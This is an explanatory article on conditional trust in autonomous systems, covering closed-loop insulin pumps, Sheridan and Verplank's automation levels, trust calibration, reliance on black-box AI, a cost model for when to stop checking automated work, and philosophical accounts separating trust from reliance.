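# Conditional trust in autonomous systems: when people accept less human control

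## What it means to trust a system on condition

Conditional trust in an autonomous system is the willingness to give up control to it only as long as one judges that it meets some standard. People express it when they say they would let the car drive, or let the software send the email, if it were reliable enough. Research on the subject covers aircraft, ships, factories, medical devices, cars, weapons and AI assistants.

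Insulin treatment is a clear example of conditional trust. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to supply it themselves. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. In a closed-loop system, a sensor reads the glucose level, an algorithm computes a dose and a pump delivers it, but the commercial versions on sale in early 2024 still required users to count carbohydrates and enter a dose before each meal. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults with Type 1 Diabetes* (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eleven adults who had spent eight weeks on a system that required neither. Most had been apprehensive. One man of 33 said that after years with the disease "you think you're the only person who can control it", and another carried his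 old pump around for the first couple of weeks in case he lost confidence in the new one. By the end all eleven had handed over control, most of them after a period of watching the device work. They had volunteered for a trial, so they may have been more willing than other patients to try the system.

### The basic terms

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both uncertainty and vulnerability matter. For example, someone without diabetes does not depend on an insulin pump and so has no occasion to trust it.

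Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the task, whatever one feels about it. Lee and See distinguished it from trust because earlier writers had used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. In the most widely used definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". Lee and See instead treated trust as part of a chain, taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Both accounts are still current, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) treats them as the two influential models from psychology.

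Usage figures alone are poor evidence of trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also use systems they are not willing to trust. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of people used AI regularly, while only 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone willing to trust AI used it regularly, at least 20% of respondents used it without being willing to trust it. The survey reached over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

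Three further terms describe the machine and the division of work:

- Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions.
- Delegation means handing a task to the system, along with some authority over how to do it.
- Monitoring means watching or checking the system's work so as to be able to step in.

People who delegate control to a system often still have to monitor it, which is a different job from controlling it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially where society still holds the monitor responsible for the outcome.

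### The steps between manual control and full automation

Few systems are fully manual or fully automatic. The standard way to describe the levels in between is a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised and that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed further in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The scale is outlined below.

| Level | Division of work between computer and person |
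|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
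| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only when its program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts with no part for the person |

The largest change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the system acts only if a person agrees, but from level 6 on it acts unless a person objects, so inattention now allows an action instead of preventing it.

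Parasuraman and his co-authors added that a task has four stages, which a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hybrid closed-loop insulin system, for example, adjusts insulin between meals without asking the user, at around level 7 on the scale, but leaves the user to count the carbohydrates and enter the dose at meals. A single level therefore can't describe how much control the user has given up.

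The scale suggests that more automation always means less human control, but users of the fully closed-loop pump, who were told not to enter doses for meals, could still set the glucose target and temporarily raise or lower delivery. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, also agreed that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems and that their predictions often don't match real-life observations. The levels are best used to describe who does what.

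### Two claims inside one sentence

A person who says "I would let the pump do it if it were reliable" is making a conditional claim, that they would accept less control if the system were reliable. This supports handing over control only when combined with a separate factual claim, that the system is reliable. Trial results and failure rates are evidence about the factual claim, but they cannot settle the conditional one, which depends on what the person ought to be willing to give up.

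In many disputes about automation, both sides accept the conditional claim but disagree about the facts. Among the pump users, a 42-year-old woman found her blood sugar "completely under control", while a 53-year-old man on the same system complained that the insulin worked too slowly and that his blood sugar was high more often than not. The difference lies partly in the users and partly in which task they have in mind. All eleven interviewees were happy with the system overnight, but their results after meals varied. *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, on an earlier hybrid system, notes that insulin needs are steadier overnight, which may make a night-time system easier to trust. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, make the same point about trust between people when they write that "to do what?" is the right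 reply to someone who asks whether you trust a person.

Others reject the conditional claim. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of interview and survey research, describes a study in which Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with implanted electrical brain stimulators about a future version that would read brain signals and adjust its own output. Some participants welcomed the idea, while others felt ambivalent or opposed it in principle. Some feared that it would distort their sense of self, and another worry was that other people might hold the device responsible for what its user said or did. A lower failure rate would not address either concern. None of these participants had used such a device, and the insulin interviews show that apprehension can fade with use. But people who object in principle may still object to a device that works well.

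People also give up control for reasons that have little to do with the machine. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, the share of patients who gave reasons for wanting no control over their stimulators rose from 53.8% to 76.9% in six months. Some were satisfied with how the stimulator worked, while others trusted the clinical team or feared harming themselves or breaking the device. Patients with these fears may give up control without having judged how reliable the device is.

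Four positions on giving up control differ in how they treat the two claims. Those who think trust should follow reliability accept the conditional claim and focus on testing the factual one. Others hold that trust goes beyond evidence of performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, says that reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust, and describes trust as an optimism that limits what a person will suspect. Defenders of human control reject the conditional claim for at least some decisions, which they would leave to people however well the machine performed. People who fear machines getting out of control doubt that a good record can show that operators could still stop or correct a system that began to act against their wishes.

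The public seems to separate competence from safety in much the same way. In all 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, people had more confidence in the technical ability of AI systems than in their safety, security and effects on society.

### "Reliable", "sensitive" and "good enough"

When people explain what persuaded them to trust a system, or what would, three judgements recur, and each requires different evidence. One is about reliability, meaning how often the system works. For example, one pump user said that the system "always worked without any issues".

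In the technical sense, a system's sensitivity is the share of relevant events it detects. In interviews, people often use "sensitive" more broadly, to include whether the system responds to the user's own state. A 66-year-old woman said that the pump had started to learn what she was doing and "responded quite quickly". A device could run for years without a fault and still be insensitive in either sense.

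People judge whether a system is "good enough" by comparison. The 33-year-old man who had been so reluctant to give up control concluded that the system was "not a hundred percent" at catching highs and lows, but that it did really well for what it was. He was weighing its lapses against the stakes and against the alternative, which for him was working out his own doses again.

An invented example shows how far these judgements can come apart. Suppose that a person with epilepsy has ten seizures a month and wears a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, which also gives 15 false alarms a month. It catches nine seizures and misses one:

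sensitivity = seizures detected ÷ all seizures = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

The wearer, however, hears 24 alarms, and only nine of them are true:

share of alarms that are true = 9 ÷ (9 + 15) = 37.5%

Suppose the manufacturer wants a single reliability figure for the detector. It could divide a 30-day month into 720 hours and count the hours in which the detector was right. If each seizure and each false alarm falls in a separate hour, the detector is wrong in 16 hours and right in 704, which gives 97.8%. A broken detector that never made a sound would score higher, at 98.6%, because it would be wrong only in the ten hours with a seizure. Most hours have no seizure, so a detector can score well on this measure without detecting any.

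The share of true alarms also depends on how often the wearer has seizures. For someone with one seizure a month, the same sensitivity and the same 15 false alarms would mean that fewer than 6% of the alarms were true. One wearer could therefore have much more reason than another to get up when the alarm sounds, even if both detectors have the same advertised sensitivity of 90%.

Whether the detector is good enough depends on how harmful a missed seizure is, how disruptive 15 interruptions are, and what the wearer would otherwise do. It may greatly help a person who sleeps alone but mainly add false alarms for someone whose partner already notices most seizures. The level of automation matters too. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* contrasts a device that warns of a coming seizure and leaves the patient to act with one that starts treatment without asking for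 consent each time. A false alarm from the first device interrupts the patient, while one from the second leads to unnecessary treatment.

### Conditional and unconditional trust

The terms "conditional trust" and "unconditional trust" come from research on organisations. Jones and George (1998) used them in *The experience and evolution of trust* to describe how trust develops between people at work. In their theory, a person's values, attitudes, moods and emotions together produce the experience of trust. As Lewicki and colleagues summarise it, two people who meet usually begin by setting aside the thought that the other may be untrustworthy, since distrust or a thorough investigation would take more effort. They act as if they shared values and treat the first encounters as a test. Conditional trust becomes unconditional when experience rewards it, but turns into distrust when it is violated.

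Some of this applies to machines. The man with the spare pump in his bag was also acting as if the new one would work, and testing it as he went. Shared values apply less easily, since an insulin pump has none, so for machines the distinction has to rest on checking. Trust is conditional while people rely on a system only if it still meets the standard, and unconditional once they would rely on it without finding out whether it does. *Trust and Adaptive Rationality*, a 2014 conference paper, proposed a single causal model for both forms, arguing that trust research had split into rational and non-rational camps and had neglected how people define their situation.

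Organisational researchers and automation researchers tend to interpret monitoring differently. In an organisational questionnaire by Cummings and Bromiley (1996), planning to monitor the other party counts as a sign of low trust. By that scoring, a pilot who monitors a good autopilot distrusts it, but on the conditional view the pilot may trust it exactly as much as is warranted.

Conditional and unconditional trust can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 16-year-old girl recalled that she used to prick her finger to check everything when she first got her pump. She had since come to regard it as proven "time and time again". Her words fit equally well with someone who checks less because the pump's record is good and someone who no longer considers whether it is reliable. Both behave alike while the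 pump works, but after a bad night only the conditional truster goes back to pricking her finger.

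## The view that control should be given up as reliability is shown

One view is that people should hand a task over to a system as evidence builds up that it can do the task well, and take it back if the evidence changes. The main attraction of this view is that, unlike a rule of always keeping control, it guards against both giving up control too soon and holding on to it for too long. Lee and See give examples of both errors. Pilots failed to step in while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, however, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

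### How trust grows with experience

In papers from 1987 and 1994, Muir gave an early account of how people come to trust machines, drawing on work by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on trust in close relationships. In her account, trust starts with predictability, when a person can anticipate what the machine will do. Dependability comes next, once the machine has behaved consistently for long enough that the person no longer attributes this to luck. The last stage is faith, a general judgment that the machine can be relied on even in new situations. Someone new to an insulin pump might first notice that it cuts her insulin when her glucose falls, and then find that it does so night after night. Eventually she might wear it through a fever, though she has no record of how it performs during one.

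The order makes sense as advice, because each stage requires more evidence than the one before, but it is less certain that people follow it. Muir and Moray tested the idea in 1996 on a simulated pasteurisation plant, and *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their results suggested the opposite order, with faith coming first. This is understandable, since a beginner has no record to go on. Zuboff's 1988 field study of workers adapting to computerised plants came closer to Muir's order. As Lee and See summarise it, the workers' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding the technology, and finally on a leap of faith.

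### Matching trust to what a system can do

Lee and See were less concerned with stages than with the information that supports trust. They sorted it into three kinds:

- Performance is what the system does, including its past reliability.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why the designers built the system, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

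For an insulin pump, performance would include how often the wearer's glucose stays in range, process would include how the algorithm computes a dose, and purpose would include whether the makers intended the pump for someone like the wearer. People also infer one of these from another. A good record suggests that the algorithm is sound, and someone who understands the algorithm can estimate how the pump will perform in a new situation.

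Trust tends to be stable when it has several of these supports, but can be fragile when it has only one. This is a difficulty for the view that trust should follow reliability alone. A wearer who knows only that the pump has worked for a year cannot tell, after one bad night, whether the failure was a one-off or the start of something worse.

Lee and See also described calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not, and too little can lead to disuse, in which they reject automation that would help them. Parasuraman and Riley had defined both terms in 1997.

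Trust can be about right on average but wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See added two concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust has poor resolution if someone trusts a seizure detector with 60% sensitivity almost as much as one with 95% sensitivity. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Trust is functionally specific if it attaches to particular tasks, such as controlling blood sugar overnight, and temporally specific if it follows changes in the system from moment to moment, for example by falling when a glucose sensor has come loose.

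In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found 96 publications that tried to calibrate people's trust, or bring it into line with what a system could do. They left out studies that only raised or lowered trust, because whether more trust is an improvement depends on how good the system is. All the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so there is much more agreement on what well-calibrated trust would be than evidence on how to produce it in people's working lives.

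### Trust in a stated contract

To calibrate trust, a person has to know what the system is supposed to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) therefore define trust in terms of a contract, which can be any commitment, legal or not, about how the system will behave, such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. They insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system should state the contract explicitly.

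They call a system trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep the contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. They call her trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does.

Their example of a credit-scoring model shows why the contract matters. Suppose the model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who wants it to be right about every applicant should not trust it. But if she learns that it is much more accurate for some kinds of applicant, she can rely on it for those, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

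Under the causal part of the definition, trust in a reliable system can still be unwarranted. A doctor might trust a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. Even if the program is excellent and her trust never leads to a mistake, it is unwarranted because she would go on trusting the program if it got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

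Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for distinguishing warranted from unwarranted trust. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how well it works, and then measure trust again. They might make the system perform worse or replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

The test can also distinguish conditional from unconditional trust, which look alike while a system works well. Researchers can run it in a simulator by secretly making the system less reliable, which would be unacceptable with a patient's pump. If people keep relying on the system after it has visibly deteriorated, their trust was not conditional on its reliability, even if they had said it was.

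Warranted distrust is useful too. A system that keeps every relevant contract may be too hard to build, but people can still benefit from an imperfect one if they know where it fails. Increasing trust is therefore not a goal in itself. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts similarly agreed that only warranted trust in medical AI should be promoted.

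### Relying on a system without understanding it

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a system reasons in an acceptable way, as when people trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from how the system behaves, as when people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Many AI systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the reasoning in between, so users may have only the system's record to judge it by.

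The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine a record of reliability can be enough. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his case sympathetically, although it argues that fairness requires explanations. Doctors often can't explain how or why a treatment works, and this harms neither their practice nor their patients. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London concludes, in a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, that "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task".

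Plausible but wrong explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. London called a blanket preference for explainable systems a lethal prejudice. If a black box makes fewer mistakes than a system that doctors can understand, choosing the understandable system means that more patients are misdiagnosed.

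Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a more general defence. They discuss computer simulations, which have too many steps for a human to check them all. If people had to check every step before they could justifiably believe a result, nobody could justifiably believe the results of most simulations. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may have been luck.

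A simulation's reliability still has to be established, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for it:

- Verification and validation show that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis shows that differently built models give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well the techniques have worked before.
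- Expert knowledge supports the assumptions and indicates what range of results is plausible.

They illustrate robustness with two epidemic simulations by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. One represented the Italian population person by person, while the other divided it into regions linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher. This agreement gives even someone who cannot follow either program a reason to believe the timing.

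Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also want reasons to believe that the tests are reliable, though they admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. Of the four sources, they regard expert knowledge on its own as rather weak evidence and validation as stronger.

On this account, a good record requires more than high accuracy. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, discuss a program by Wu and Zhang that was supposed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Durán and colleagues argue that nobody is justified in believing its output, because no scientific theory connects facial features with crime. They do think courts can be justified in relying on AI to compare faces or voices, where there is good reason to expect identifying information and where specialists have validated the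 methods.

### Objections to relying on the record

Some critics deny that the choice London describes is necessary. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an interpretable model could in principle replace any inexplicable one. London replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train. How much accuracy a designer would lose by choosing an interpretable model is a factual question, and the answer may vary by task.

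Others accept the accuracy figures but think that doctors need more than accuracy. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give patients less respectful and less effective care, even if the AI is reliable. He would allow black boxes for patients in dire situations, or where the doctor can independently confirm that the output is accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This matters because a system can't help patients if their doctors won't use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* offers some evidence for a compromise, holding that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against black boxes compelling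 where they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general.

A more damaging objection is that a system's record justifies relying on it only under conditions like those that produced the record. Durán and Formanek build this limit into their account, claiming only that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. They also warn against moving a method that has worked in one field to a completely different one. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. The evaluation deserves that trust only if the test cases represent future cases, conditions don't change much, and the score measures what is promised in the contract.

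Comparing voices for a court shows how demanding this is. A recording may come from a telephone or a microphone, in a quiet or noisy room, and the speaker may be shouting or ill. Durán and colleagues explain that the expert has to test the software on recordings that share these conditions. An expert who overlooks one of these conditions may overstate or understate the evidence, even though the software is working as designed.

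Rich Caruana and colleagues described a more dangerous case, a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have sent these patients home. The network's predictions for them were reliable only as long as they kept getting the extra treatment.

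This objection limits London's argument without refuting it. A person can rely on a black box without knowing how it works, but has to know enough about the tests, and about what affects the results, to judge whether the next case is similar to those tested. Someone who knew how the hospitals treated asthma could have spotted the problem without understanding the network.

### When checking is no longer worth its cost

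Even when a system has a good record under conditions like those in which it will be used, whether people should stop checking it also depends on how much harm an error could do. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes estimating how likely a system is to keep its contract and combining that estimate with an analysis of risks and consequences. The result would help decide the level of human involvement on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale.

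For the choice between checking every output and checking none, a simple comparison of costs is enough. It needs four quantities:

- *e* is the system's error rate, the share of tasks that it gets wrong.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *k* is the share of errors that the checker catches.
- *c* is the cost of checking one task.

Assume that catching an error avoids the whole loss. Without checking, the average cost per task is *e* × *L*. With checking, a person pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that slip through:

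cost with checking = *c* + *e* × (1 − *k*) × *L*

Checking therefore saves *e* × *k* × *L* per task and costs *c*. It is worth dropping when

*e* × *k* × *L* < *c*, which is the same as *e* < *c* ÷ (*k* × *L*)

The right-hand side of the second version is the good-enough threshold. Below that error rate, checking costs more than it saves.

One example is a program that pays a company's invoices. A wrong payment costs the company 1,000 units of currency, and having a clerk check an invoice costs 4. The table gives the threshold for this case and two variations.

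| Loss per error (*L*) | Share of errors caught (*k*) | Cost of a check (*c*) | Drop checking if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 4 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

If an error costs ten times as much, the program has to make errors one-tenth as often before the company should stop checking. This fits the common view that higher stakes call for a better track record.

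The last row is more troubling. The stakes are the same as in the first row, but the clerk now catches only one in five errors instead of four in five, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2%. With a program that has a 1% error rate, the company would check its work in the first case but not in the last. It would stop checking because the clerk is worse at catching errors, even though the program is no more reliable.

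The threshold therefore shows only whether a particular check is worth its cost. A check can be worthless because the system hardly ever fails or because the checker hardly ever notices when it does. In the second case, the company may do better to improve the checking, for example by giving the clerk more time or a second source to compare against. The share of errors caught may also change with the system's reliability, since Parasuraman and Riley list reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

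### The comparison with doing the task oneself

Even if checking a system's work isn't worthwhile, letting it act alone may be a mistake, because a person could do the task instead. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* compares doctors with AI in this way for decisions about whether further treatment would be futile. Doctors can explain their predictions but may be less accurate than an AI, whose greater accuracy might make up for its lack of transparency.

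The invoice example can include this option. Let *h* be the clerk's own error rate and *w* the cost of the time it takes to process an invoice by hand. If the clerk's errors cost as much as the program's, then

cost of doing it by hand = *w* + *h* × *L*

Suppose that the program gets 1% of invoices wrong, that the clerk gets 0.3% wrong, and that processing an invoice by hand costs 5. An error still costs 1,000 and a check still costs 4. The average cost per invoice is then:

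| Who does the work | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|
| Program, checked by a clerk who catches 80% of its errors | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Clerk, by hand | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Program, unchecked | 10 |
| Program, checked by a clerk who catches 20% of its errors | 4 + 8 = 12 |

If the checker is good, the company should use the program and check its work. With a poor checker, the program costs 10 unchecked and 12 checked, but the clerk can do the job for 8, so the company should take back control and give the job to the clerk. A manager who looked only at the threshold would instead give up control by running the program unchecked.

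The machine can also do better in this comparison. If the clerk got 2% of invoices wrong, doing the work by hand would cost 25, and even the unchecked program would be much better. A system doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be the right choice if the person it replaces is worse at the task. This is the strongest point in favour of letting control follow reliability, because when people insist on doing a task themselves, everyone who depends on them bears the consequences of their errors.

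Lee and See's idea of specificity applies here too, because a program can be reliable enough on average and still need checking on some tasks. Suppose the program gets 0.3% of invoices wrong overall, which is below the 0.5% threshold for a good checker. If nine invoices in ten are routine and have an error rate of 0.1%, the unusual tenth must have an error rate of 2.1%. Each check costs 4, and it saves an average of 16.8 on an unusual invoice but only 0.8 on a routine one, so the company should stop checking routine invoices and keep checking the unusual ones.

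Checking also reveals the error rate, a benefit the calculation leaves out. If the company stops checking altogether, it may not notice when a supplier changes its invoice format and the program starts to fail. The clerk could instead check a random sample of one invoice in twenty, or 500 in every 10,000, at a cost of 2,000 instead of 40,000. A clerk who catches 80% of errors would expect to find about one in the sample while the error rate is 0.3%, and about twelve if it rose to 3%. Without such checks, a company that says it trusts the program only as long as it is reliable would have little way of knowing when to stop trusting it.

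## The view that trust stops asking for evidence

A company that checks a sample of its program's invoices is updating its estimate of how often the program gets them right. Many philosophers would say that the company relies on the program but does not trust it, because they do not think trust is an estimate of reliability. Some of them think trust is an attitude towards another person's motives, which rules out trusting a machine. Others think it is a settled habit of not questioning someone or something, which people can have towards a machine or even a rope.

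### Trust and mere reliance

The modern discussion begins with Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. One of her examples is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down, because they were relying only on his habits. Someone who trusts relies on another person's goodwill, which makes betrayal possible.

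People can therefore keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier describes shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at their local shop. They may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They might even judge the food to be as safe as before, but they would still buy it with suspicion.

Goodwill matters because trust usually involves discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter cannot foresee every problem. If the mailboxes were sealed, as they were in Washington on Inauguration Day, the parent would trust the child to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. But people who abuse their discretion can pass off the result as an honest mistake. Baier concludes that people who trust are especially vulnerable to harm they have not yet noticed.

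Baier (1991), in *Trust*, called trust an alternative to vigilance. She argued that to trust people is to let them decide how best to serve one's interests and "to delay the accounting for a while". Her account differs most from a running estimate of reliability in how people respond to a bad result. Someone who was only estimating would lower the estimate, while someone who trusts gives the other person the benefit of the doubt and waits. Baier did not think that reasonable trust could ignore evidence altogether. It needs good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. The second condition is easily met, as when people fall asleep on a train among strangers.

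### Goodwill, responsiveness and commitment

According to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), most later philosophers kept Baier's contrast but dropped her emphasis on goodwill. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor because the doctor is professional, without expecting goodwill. In 1996 Karen Jones described trust as a feeling of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. Her later work focused on responsiveness, which means that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to do what that person is counting on them to do.

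Jones also imagined a world in which everyone is moral, fully rational and transparent to everyone else, but nobody is motivated by other people's dependence on them. People there could predict one another perfectly and would be quite safe, but they could not directly enlist each other's help. If Jones is right that this world lacks something important, trust must be more than an accurate estimate of what others will do, since people there already have that.

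Katherine Hawley (2014) based trust on commitment instead. In her view, to trust people to do something is to believe they have committed to doing it and to rely on them to do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts her account with the goodwill view, using her example of a person who regularly has lunch to spare. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but the person never committed to providing them, so the colleague has no reason to feel betrayed when there are none.

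### Why a machine could be relied on but not trusted

An insulin pump meets none of these conditions. It has no goodwill towards its wearer, does not treat her dependence as a reason to work, and has made no commitment to her. On all three accounts, she can rely on the pump but cannot trust it. In Baier's own example of automation, a woman says she can trust a friend to remember her birthday because his bank has a standing order to send flowers. Baier thinks she would have to be speaking ironically. The delivery no longer depends on his concern for her.

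Hatherley argued similarly that it is not appropriate to trust medical AI if trust requires the motives that matter between people. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that this argument presupposes that trust is a relation between humans. They prefer an account that still separates trust from reliance but also applies to machines.

The dispute is partly about what the word "trust" means. Even if a person can only rely on her pump, not trust it, she still has to decide whether to rely on it, and for that she needs evidence that it is reliable. The distinction between trust and reliance is more useful for working out who has let her down if the pump fails. Sanford Goldberg argues that people who feel betrayed by a designed object are really holding its designers to account. A pump wearer does depend on the manufacturer to honour commitments, such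 as warning her about a fault.

Nguyen doubts that this covers every case. Climbers who wonder whether to trust an old rope want to know whether the rope is still sound after years of use, not what its manufacturer intended. He also notes that the builders of some machine-learning systems do not understand how those systems work, so trust in the builders cannot fully explain trust in the systems.

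### Trust as not asking

Nguyen proposes instead that people trust something when they rely on it and have stopped asking whether it will work. He formally defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". This attitude has two layers: a disposition to accept straight away that X will do P, and a disposition to turn aside questions about that acceptance.

Nguyen contrasts walking on a pavement, where he thinks about other things, with crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes, where he examines the ground before each step. He relies on the ground in both places, putting his full weight on it, but he trusts it only on the pavement.

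Climbing shows how people get from one attitude to the other. Beginners often know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, yet worry about the rope all the way up. The climbing instructor Arno Ilgner has them climb a little above their last anchor and jump off, repeatedly, until they are bored. Then they climb a little higher and start again. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. The falls add evidence, but their main purpose is to turn evidence the climber already has into a settled state of mind.

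The clearest sign that this state of mind differs from an estimate comes from Nguyen's own life. Another driver lost control on a narrow highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen would have assessed the average driver just as he had before, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could not stop being suspicious of them. If his recollection is right, his trust disappeared while his estimate stayed the same. But this is one person's memory of his own beliefs, and the crash may have raised his estimate of the danger without his realising it.

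Nguyen also has to explain how an object could betray anyone. He answers that people feel betrayed by things they have made part of their own functioning. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, but a sudden failure of a car's steering feels more like a betrayal by one's own hands or memory. He admits that many philosophers find this use of "betrayal" bizarre, but says the attitude matters more to him than the word. He wants to describe a second form of trust, not replace the accounts based on goodwill or commitment.

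### Reliance without monitoring

Another group of philosophers defines trust by the absence of supervision. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) builds on the work of Mariarosaria Taddeo, who studied trust among artificial agents, programs that interact and act autonomously. For Taddeo, trustworthiness is a guarantee that the other agent will act as expected without supervision, and an artificial agent can calculate it from past performance. Trusting another agent then saves the effort of both doing the task and supervising it.

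Ferrario and colleagues think that requiring a guarantee for trust is too demanding. Most people who trust have only a confident belief that the other party will act reliably enough to make reliance worthwhile, and some, like small children, may not have even that. Ferrario and colleagues therefore begin with "simple trust", a willingness to rely on someone or something without intending to collect or process any further information about whether it can do the job. A person who has investigated a system thoroughly can still have simple trust in it, as long as she does not plan to investigate any more.

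They call the belief that something is trustworthy reflective trust. The full form, which they call paradigmatic trust, combines this belief with simple trust. Each can also occur without the other:

| | Believes the system is trustworthy | Does not believe this |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on it without further checks | Paradigmatic trust | Simple trust only |
| Not willing to do so | Reflective trust only | No trust |

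One person can have different kinds of trust in the same system. The paper's example is a data scientist who helps build a prediction program for a company's new product. She knows how the program works and has good reason to believe that its predictions are reliable, so her trust in them is paradigmatic. She knows too little about the company to judge whether the program will serve its business goals, but she may trust it to do so anyway, which is simple trust alone. *Caveat usor* (2023), a paper on trust and vigilance towards AI, describes this account and Nguyen's as similar. Both can apply to machines, and neither requires a person to hold any belief about motives.

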